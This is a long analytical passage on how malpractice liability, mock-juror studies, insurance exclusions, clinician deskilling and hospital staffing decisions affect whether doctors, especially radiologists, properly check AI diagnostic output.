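The American judge Learned Hand put the economic argument into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. English courts weigh similar factors without using the formula, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

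Suppose a check takes $20 of a reviewer's time and removes a 0.2% chance of a $50,000 loss. The check prevents $100 of losses on average, so a reviewer who always had to pay for the loss would do it. But if only one such loss in fifty leads to a claim, skipping the check saves the reviewer $20 of time and adds only $2 in expected claims. A skipped check would lead to a claim about once in 25,000 times, so a claim would have to cost the reviewer more than $500,000 before checking saved them money.

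One in fifty is a realistic figure. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting. *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) found that 97% of such patients in those states did not sue, and that elderly and poor patients were especially unlikely to sue. Both studies are old, but before the woman in the opening case could sue, someone would still have to look at her first scan again and tell her that the tumour was visible.

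Many claims also involve care that doesn't appear to have been negligent. In the Utah and Colorado sample, 14 of the 18 patients who filed claims had received care with no discernible negligence. This weakens the incentive further, because a doctor gains less from being careful if careful doctors get sued too.

Doctors also have insurance, which pays most of what they would otherwise owe. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) write in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* that insurance does not cover the stress, lost time and damage to their reputation. They report that 31% of American doctors have been sued at some point, though more than 70% of those suits ended without a payment. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore make doctors more careful than the $2 figure implies. In a survey of breast imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, this fear was the third most common source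 of stress and affected over half of them.

Still, there is little evidence that this fear improves care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Fifteen of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no link with doctors' liability risk, and none of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found one. An editorial in the same issue of *JAMA*, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argued that the review had combined subtle legal changes with very different measures, such as insurance premiums, which may have hidden real effects. It also pointed out that doctors tend to know little about the law and do not respond much to actual differences in their risk. That may explain the weak results, but it also gives reason to doubt that changing liability law would affect how carefully doctors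 check AI.

The clinical standard doctors are held to may matter more than how much they have to pay in damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found some evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no sign that it got worse when states capped damages for pain and suffering. A legislature that wants doctors to check AI output properly might therefore achieve more by defining an adequate check, as Utah's draft law does, than by raising damages.

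### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' views in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 652 adults to imagine serving on a jury in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 to do the same for a missed lung cancer. Participants read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

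| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct flag from the AI raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms brought that share back to a level not significantly different from the one with no AI. The same information helped the radiologist much less in the cancer case, perhaps because participants saw the disease or its outcome differently. Bernstein suggested that people tend to assume AI gets everything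 right, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

The opening case resembles the versions in which the AI also missed the abnormality. Jurors treated that radiologist about the same as one who had worked without AI, which is encouraging because the AI's wrong draft did not excuse the radiologist who signed it. But they became more lenient when they learned that the AI was rarely wrong when it cleared a scan. A low error rate shows that the tool is generally good, but it doesn't show that the radiologist looked properly at this scan. As tools improve, automation complacency will tend to grow, and if jurors accept low error rates as a defence, the legal pressure to check will weaken at the same time.

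In 2026 Bernstein's team published a second study, in *Nature Health*, on how radiologists use AI. In the case it tested, the AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist then ruled out. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, while 53% blamed one who had also read it beforehand. That 53% is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study, so reading the scan first as well may remove most of the added blame.

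The researchers thought jurors might reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. Deference is an odd explanation, since both radiologists had overruled the machine. Jurors may have thought two readings were more careful than one. Either way, the first reading is a sensible precaution against automation bias, though it takes some extra time. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would also help a radiologist's defence when the AI misses the abnormality, as happened in the opening case.

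### When following the AI protects a doctor

An earlier experiment found that jurors can be forgiving of doctors who follow bad AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, used an example from Price, Gerke and Cohen's article on the eight ways a doctor can respond to AI. In the example, a dose of chemotherapy harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and her doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

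Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with participants recruited in 2023 and 2024. These are the average ratings from American adults in both studies:

| Dose the patient received | Did the AI recommend it? | 2021 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
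| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and the same harm, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in the first study and 0.42 in the second. In both, it affected the rating more than whether the dose was standard. The smaller effect in the second study could mean people have become less impressed by AI, but the samples may also have differed in other ways.

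These results complicate the advice that Price and his co-authors drew from malpractice law. In their analysis, a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability even after ignoring better advice from the AI. Mock jurors did not clearly favor that doctor over one who followed the AI's non-standard advice. They slightly preferred the doctor who followed the AI in the first study and rated the two about equally in the second.

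Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors were more lenient than the American public, but they too gave their lowest rating to a colleague who had rejected the AI's standard advice. Relying on experts instead of a jury might therefore not remove the pressure to agree with AI.

Tobia and colleagues saw their findings as good news because they suggest that malpractice law will not stop doctors from using helpful AI. But the same findings give a doctor little legal reason to question a standard recommendation that looks wrong for a particular patient. In Bernstein's study, agreeing with an AI that was wrong did not protect radiologists as clearly. One possible reason is that a radiologist can see the abnormality on the scan, whereas jurors may see choosing a dose as a matter of judgment.

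The main limit of all these studies is that they measured how people judge doctors, not whether doctors change how they work in response. Participants read a short written scenario without hearing opposing experts or arguing with other jurors. They judged only cases that had ended in harm, so nobody assessed a doctor who correctly overruled the AI and whose patient was unharmed. Most real claims settle before trial, although what the parties think a jury would do affects the settlement. Courts have also decided too few cases involving medical AI to compare with the experiments.

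### Whether overruling a better machine could be negligent

Courts may eventually have to decide whether a doctor can breach the duty of care by overruling a system that is more accurate than most doctors. Michael Froomkin and two co-authors predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require doctors to use such systems for some kinds of diagnosis. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that English law imposes no general duty on doctors to follow them.

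Under *Bolam* (1957), an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz thinks that a doctor should have to justify rejecting an AI recommendation only if three conditions hold:

1. Regulators have approved the system, and it suits the patient.
2. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it, or doctors generally accept it.
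3. The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

Even then, the doctor could overrule the AI for a good reason, such as evidence that it performs badly on patients like this one. Unease about AI would not be enough. A doctor who followed the AI despite contrary test results could also be negligent.

Berz mainly argues that a system's average accuracy does not settle an individual case. A system that beats the average doctor may not beat a particular doctor with a particular patient, and it may do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. This is convincing when the difference in accuracy is small, but less so when it is as large as in Microsoft's October 2026 study, where MAI-DxO solved more than twice as many very hard cases as generalist doctors did. In an earlier Microsoft test that Berz cites, the ratio was more than four to one. A doctor would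 need a specific reason to override a system with a record like that, such as an allergy missing from the notes.

The third condition is also open to question. Berz accepts that doctors can rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because those trials met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. If AI systems had to pass equally demanding trials, doctors would have less need for an explanation of each output. Berz does not cover generative AI, so the argument may need adapting for a tool that drafts whole reports.

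Written records could affect the outcome of these disputes. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital that failed to record the AI's output and the doctor's response. The EU's AI Act requires those who deploy high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. In the opening case, another doctor found the tumour after fourteen months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them before anyone needed them. Good records protect a doctor who had a sound reason to disagree with the AI, but they also preserve every flag that the doctor dismissed. Some hospitals store the AI's marks permanently with the images.

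Under Utah's draft law, neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself breach the standard of care, according to Nonalgorithmic. The draft includes a presumption in favour of clinicians who act on a wrong output, but Nonalgorithmic mentions no equivalent for those who reject a correct one. Legislators could reduce the pressure to defer to the AI by protecting doctors who record a good clinical reason for overruling it.

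### Ordering another test

A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can order another scan instead of accepting or rejecting the flag. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about an increase in defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or avoid risky procedures mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Suppose an AI tool flags 100 scans, half of them wrongly, and a careful radiologist could confidently dismiss 40 of the 50 false alarms. Dismissing those 40 would spare the patients more tests, but after one mistake the radiologist could face jurors who know that the AI was right. Ordering follow-up scans for all 100 costs the radiologist almost nothing, because patients and their insurers pay. The radiologist may therefore order too many follow-up scans when the AI flags something, and may also check too little of what it clears.

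This could happen even if radiologists do not trust the AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Only two said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and fewer than one in five thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

Evidence from before AI gives some support to the concern. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study of American military hospitals, where doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for active-duty patients, who cannot sue them. Some studies of less drastic changes, such as caps on damages, found less imaging, while others found more or no change. Perhaps a cap does little to reassure doctors who mainly fear being sued at all. None of this research measured how doctors respond to AI flags, so a hospital that introduces an AI flagging tool should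 track how many extra tests follow and how many of them find anything.

### What insurers exclude, price and ask

Insurers are starting to decide which AI mistakes they will pay for. Malpractice insurance covers a professional's errors, while general liability insurance covers a business against claims such as a visitor's fall or an injury from something it sold. So far the clearest changes are in general liability. In 2026 three optional exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers, according to Lockton's *SPOTLIGHT*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that one removes cover for injuries and property damage connected with a company's products or finished work. If the developer of a report-drafting tool had a policy with that exclusion and no other cover, an injured patient could win in court but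 struggle to collect damages.

Some exclusions also apply to professional work. Berkley, an American insurer, has written one for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It also excludes claims over a failure to identify AI content produced by someone else. In a lawyer's policy, that wording might exclude a claim over fake cases the lawyer failed to notice in an opponent's brief.

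Doctors seem to be less affected. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would defend doctors against claims in which AI had played a role. It said some other insurers were adding special terms or separate AI cover, which may treat FDA-approved tools differently from experimental ones. The law firm Fenwick reports that, more generally, some insurers are raising premiums, asking about AI on application forms or refusing to cover the risk.

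It is too early to know how common the exclusions will become. State regulators had approved about 41% of the generative AI exclusions filed in early 2026 and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. But insurers often file wording they do not use immediately. The analysts cited there expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that a customer discloses and can audit. That would be better than a blanket exclusion, which gives professionals a reason to hide their use of AI and can leave injured people without compensation.

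A malpractice insurer could go further and offer lower premiums to hospitals that measure their radiologists' catch rates or require them to read images before seeing the AI's result. But insurers pay only for injuries that lead to claims. In the earlier example, a skipped check costs the insurer about $2, the same as for an uninsured reviewer, so the insurer has little reason to demand a check that costs $20. It has a stronger reason to require a second look whenever a radiologist overrules an AI flag, because the radiologist is more likely to lose in court if that decision is wrong.

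## Whether the skill to check survives when AI does the work

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may check every scan carefully, but this helps patients only if the radiologist can still recognise a tumour the AI missed. Most radiologists learned to do that by reading scans themselves, and AI may give them less of that practice. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

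The evidence so far is mixed on whether professionals lose skill when they use AI. Experienced doctors in Poland found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after they began using AI, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. The evidence is better that people learn less when they let AI do an unfamiliar task for them.

### Why employers may want less skilled work

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers have reasons to take skill out of jobs even when skilled workers do them well. A craft worker both plans a job and carries it out. If managers move the planning to an office, they can pay skilled wages to only a few people and hire cheaper workers to follow instructions. They also gain control, because workers who do not understand the whole process find it harder to set their own pace or argue with the plan. Braverman, a former coppersmith,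 thought the same thing was happening to office work, according to *Defending Marx and Braverman*. He did not claim that all work steadily gets simpler, although Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that many readers have reduced the book to that claim.

A hospital that uses AI to draft reports could follow Braverman's pattern by hiring less qualified staff to confirm them. But a worker on Braverman's production line only had to follow the plan, while a reviewer has to notice when the AI is wrong. A reviewer without the skill to do that would serve no purpose.

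The historian David Noble applied a similar argument to machine tools, which cut metal parts. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed record-playback, in which a machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology backed a rival method, numerical control, in which programmers turned a mathematical description of the part into instructions for the machine. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist for each new part, but numerical control let managers move that work to an office.

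Numerical control won out over record-playback even though it was expensive. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, according to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of notes on Noble's work. The developers had assumed that programming would be easy because they did not realise how much machinists knew. In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble concluded that powerful institutions had shaped the technology to suit themselves. He acknowledged that record-playback had technical shortcomings too, so managers' desire for control was probably not the only reason it failed.

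In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and James Fallows questioned how far Noble's conclusion applied. Kuttner, who ran a company that served machine shops, wrote that large aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting but owned fewer than 10% of the machines. He argued that numerical control made the work in small workshops more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

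In the 1980s, the sociologists Kenneth Spenner and Paul Attewell examined evidence from many occupations and found that some jobs had come to require less skill and others more. Paul Adler, who studied automation at Stanford, argued that it could raise the skills a job requires. This is plausible when someone who has spent years doing a single step by hand becomes responsible for a whole automated process.

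Noble's case is still useful for hospitals because it shows that the same task can be automated in ways that keep or remove the expert's part in it. Radiologists still read every scan if a tool points out possible misses after they have finished, but not if it writes the first draft of the report, even when both tools use the same software to find tumours.

### Three ways to lose the skill

AI could reduce the number of people able to check its work in three ways, which need different kinds of evidence:

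- **Practised experts get worse.** Researchers can test this by comparing the same people's unaided work before and after they start using AI.
- **Juniors never become good.** This requires comparing the unaided work of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it, preferably years later.
- **Employers stop hiring for the skill.** The evidence would be in job descriptions, staffing and pay. Tests of individual doctors would miss it, because those who remain may be as good as ever.

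If AI reduced a hospital's image readings by as much as it did in the Swedish MASAI trial, and the hospital then employed fewer radiologists, each one might read as many images as before and keep their skills. But there would be fewer radiologists to notice a problem with the AI.

Surveys of doctors' opinions cannot measure any of these losses, because doctors can worry about a loss that has not happened or fail to notice a real one. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88% of physicians were concerned about losing skills to AI, which is a good reason to study the problem.

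### Whether experienced doctors get worse

The best-known evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

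The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and adenomas are more common in older people. But after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

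Workload is a more serious problem for the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

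The detection rate also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, as would happen if those clinics had just had an unusually good few months. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

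| Doctors | Before AI, unaided | After starting AI, unaided | When researchers took the second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While the doctors still used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the doctors had stopped using AI |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Several of them also did only a few colonoscopies in that phase.

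The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital with AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. The setting is closer to the Polish one because AI remained in use in the other rooms. But the hospital did not randomly assign patients to rooms, and three years of experience could again have offset a loss of skill.

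Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits, and it seems more likely than a permanent loss within three months. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses in a later reply to critics. A bad habit and a lost skill have the same result for a patient whose colonoscopy is done without AI, but the difference matters to the hospital because a habit may be easier to correct.

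The loss may also matter less if AI makes up for it. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found that 0.11% of American patients developed colorectal cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements in care may explain some of the difference. In Poland, however, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their rate before AI arrived. AI appeared to help only when compared with the same doctors' unaided work after it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials could exaggerate AI's benefits in the same way if doctors in the comparison group also use AI at other times.

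The three studies tested whether doctors could find growths on their own, but none measured how often doctors catch AI errors. A reviewer needs to be able to find growths unaided to notice the ones the AI misses, but a doctor with that skill may still defer to the AI when it is on.

### Whether juniors learn

Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, found a clearer loss of practice among trainee surgeons. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he observed traditional and robotic surgery at five sites for two years and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, so trainees begin with simple tasks and gradually take on more. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control all the instruments alone, and the trainee often just watches. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice"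 as a result.

A minority of trainees became competent anyway, through what Beane called shadow learning. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators, watched recordings, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals tolerated this because it produced some capable surgeons, but it is a risky way to train people.

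These robots did not make decisions, so Beane's research is evidence about lost practice, not about AI. But an AI tool that drafts reports could affect radiology trainees in a similar way. At teaching hospitals, trainees often write the first version of a report and a senior radiologist corrects it. If the AI writes the first version, the trainee may lose both the practice and the corrections. Junior lawyers who no longer do their own research could have the same problem.

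Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning by asking 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

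The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. The results within the AI group varied widely:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it to find or fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% |
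| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |

These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The quiz measured what people remembered after about half an hour of work, which doesn't show what they would know after a year in a job. The assistant was GPT-4o, an old model that could only chat. Shen and Tamkin expect that tools that do more of the work will reduce learning further.

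Later experiments have produced conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had used an AI assistant did 0.27 standard deviations better in later work without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. But people who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people did worse on later unaided work after getting AI help, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

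Together, the experiments suggest that AI can teach people who use it to understand a task and hold back those who use it to avoid the task. This may also explain why the less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no loss. Their AI marked suspicious spots, but they still had to steer the instrument, inspect the bowel and decide what each spot was. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving such tools to trainees first, because trainees benefited most while using them. That seems reasonable when the tool leaves trainees most of the work, but it doesn't justify giving them finished reports to approve.

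### What a licence can show

A reviewer needs the skill to check when the AI makes a mistake, but a licence shows only that they met a standard when they qualified. Renewal usually depends on fees and hours of continuing education, not on a new test of the work. The original qualification may not have covered the relevant skill either. Axios' *AI unready* (2019) reports Beane's finding that doctors were finishing their training licensed to operate with robots, though most had barely learned how.

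Loss of skill weakens every rule that relies on a licensed reviewer. Utah's draft law, for instance, would require a licensed provider with enough time and information to judge each output, but a provider could have both and still be out of practice. The radiologist in the opening case could have spent ten minutes on the scan and still missed the tumour because they had read few scans without an AI draft in recent years.

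Malpractice law may not correct the problem either. It can penalise a radiologist who has fallen behind colleagues, but if the whole profession gets worse at reading scans without AI, the standard of care could fall too. Most radiologists might then miss a tumour that most would have spotted in 2020, and the patient would find it harder to prove negligence. Expert witnesses who trained before AI might keep the standard up until they retire.

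### How to keep reviewers in practice

One remedy is for doctors to work regularly without AI. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it is not necessarily harmful for doctors to practise some skills less and spend the time on others, as people did when calculators arrived. They say this becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend scheduled sessions with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

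The separate records are a good idea, because a hospital that looks only at results with AI could not tell whether its doctors were getting worse at working without it. The case for the sessions is less certain. The Polish doctors were doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, a few practice sessions a month might not prevent it. Patients may also be worse off on days without AI if the tool works well. Radiologists can avoid that risk by practising on old scans with known diagnoses, which would also show them what they missed.

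Radiologists who read each scan before seeing the AI's result would get practice on every scan and an immediate second opinion. This precaution also made mock jurors less likely to blame a radiologist. However, Sánchez presents forming a view before consulting AI as an idea that still needs testing, and nobody has shown that it preserves skill over several years. A hospital that could not spare the time for this could hide the AI's draft for a random one in ten scans, which would give radiologists some practice and continually measure how well they perform without AI.

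Trainees probably need more than that. A teaching hospital could require them to write their own report before opening the AI's version, and have a senior radiologist discuss the differences with them. It could also set the software to give hints or explanations before a full answer. The experiments on learning support this approach, but they lasted minutes or days, while radiologists train for years.

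Licensing boards could also re-examine professionals, just as aviation regulators require airline pilots to pass regular simulator checks. A useful exam for radiologists would include some scans without an AI draft report and some with a wrong one, since finding a tumour and rejecting a confidently worded draft are different skills. The exam would measure skill better than counting hours of classes, although people are more careful in an exam than at the end of a busy shift.

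An exam short enough to be practical could identify only large losses of skill in one person. If a radiologist found 70% of the tumours in a test with 80 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall as small as the one found in Poland in a single doctor, a clinic would need results from about 800 colonoscopies before the fall and another 800 after it. Boards could use exams to find people who can no longer safely review AI's work, but hospitals would have to combine results from many doctors to notice a gradual decline.

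## Who controls the reviewer's time, staffing and authority

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the doctor who leads America's largest public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, told a business forum, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He added that regulation would have to change first. Under his proposal, AI would read each image first, and radiologists would look only at those it flagged as abnormal. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI* reports that he expects "major savings", because radiologists have become more expensive as demand for scans has grown, and that he thinks AI could give more women access to breast cancer screening.

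Two other hospital chiefs on the panel were sympathetic to the idea. Sandra Scott, who runs a Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, called it "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center network said that when his hospitals' AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

Katz was proposing a kind of managerial substitution, in which managers replace an expert's judgment with AI, cheaper staff, quotas or procedures that they control. It takes four main forms:

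- **Removing the expert.** AI clears a scan and no radiologist looks at it.
- **Using a cheaper reviewer.** Someone with less training or lower pay checks the AI's draft.
- **Raising the number of outputs per reviewer.** A radiologist still signs every report but has half as long for each.
- **Overruling the expert.** A professional objects and a manager goes ahead anyway.

Patients are least likely to notice a heavier workload, because the same radiologist's name stays on the report.

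### Removing the radiologist

Katz's plan would let radiologists correct the AI's false alarms but not its misses. The tool in the opening case recorded no abnormality, so under a plan like this no radiologist would have opened the scan. The plan's safety depends on how many cancers the AI misses in the scans it clears.

Lubarsky's figure would be excellent if it included every missed cancer, but it may include only those that somebody noticed soon afterwards. It is much lower than the rate in the Swedish MASAI trial, where about 16 in every 10,000 women screened with AI had a cancer diagnosed before their next appointment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the trial included women at high risk, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Lubarsky's figure leaves some misses out.

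Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that letting AI read scans alone would immediately harm and kill patients. That prediction is hard to assess without following up the scans AI clears. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' expertise but not technology that replaces it.

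Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiology labour makes up less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the county expects an annual shortfall of $1.2 billion within four years. These figures are a good reason not to expect AI to rescue a hospital's finances, but $92 million could still pay for a lot of care. They also don't address Katz's argument about access, because a hospital that can afford radiologists may still be unable to find enough of them.

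Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, was more concerned about liability. Seth argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that without a radiologist, the hospital, the referring doctor and the vendor could each deny responsibility. Rad AI sells tools for radiologists, so it has an interest in keeping them, but Utah's draft law tries to address the same problem.

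Radiologists disagree about whether AI is ready to read chest X-rays alone. In an informal poll by RSNA, a radiology society, 68.4% of respondents thought it was not, and 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, a radiologist who argued that it was. Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, reports Jha's comparison with blood tests, where no pathologist recounts the white cells after a machine has counted them. The comparison is useful partly because laboratories check the machine in another way, by regularly running samples with known values through it. Hospitals could do the same with old scans.

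NYC Health + Hospitals does not seem to have replaced any radiologists with AI since Katz spoke. He had asked his fellow executives to press for changes to New York's rules, but state changes would not be enough for mammograms, because federal law requires a certified physician to interpret each one and sign the report. Inspectors normally visit each clinic every year, and the government can fine a clinic up to $10,000 per violation or suspend its certificate.

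A month after the forum, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to change that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 8526* (2026) would let "a machine-learning or artificial intelligence system" interpret mammograms and remove the requirement for a physician's signature. It would do this by adding a few words to the existing law, so the AI would apparently have to be certified by a medical board and meet continuing medical education requirements. The bill sets no error rate or other test suited to software. The House sent it to committee in April.

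Europe has moved faster. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Each remaining mammogram still needs at least one radiologist to read it. Each country's screening programme can decide whether to use the AI.

In the largest published study of Vara's software, radiologists still read the scans and chose when to use the AI, so the study does not test this arrangement, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. Vara monitors each clinic and can return it to full radiologist reading if cancer detection or other measures move outside set limits, according to MedTech Dive. This should catch a sudden failure, but a small rise in missed cancers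 would be harder to spot because many would not be found until the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

### Cheaper reviewers and heavier workloads

Professions usually resist cheaper reviewers. The New York State Radiological Society's *Testimony Submitted for the Joint Legislative Public Hearing on Health* (February 2026) opposed a budget proposal to let physician assistants do more. Radiologists may be right about particular tasks, but they also have incomes to protect.

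British breast screening offers some evidence that less expensive staff can do specialised work well. Radiographers normally take the images, but some are specially trained to read mammograms too. A 2023 study by Yan Chen and colleagues, covering more than a million women, compared these radiographers with radiologists and found no clear difference in how many cancers they detected. The radiographers have postgraduate training and must read thousands of mammograms a year, and a second person also reads the images. A hospital that gave AI drafts to an untrained assistant could not expect the same results.

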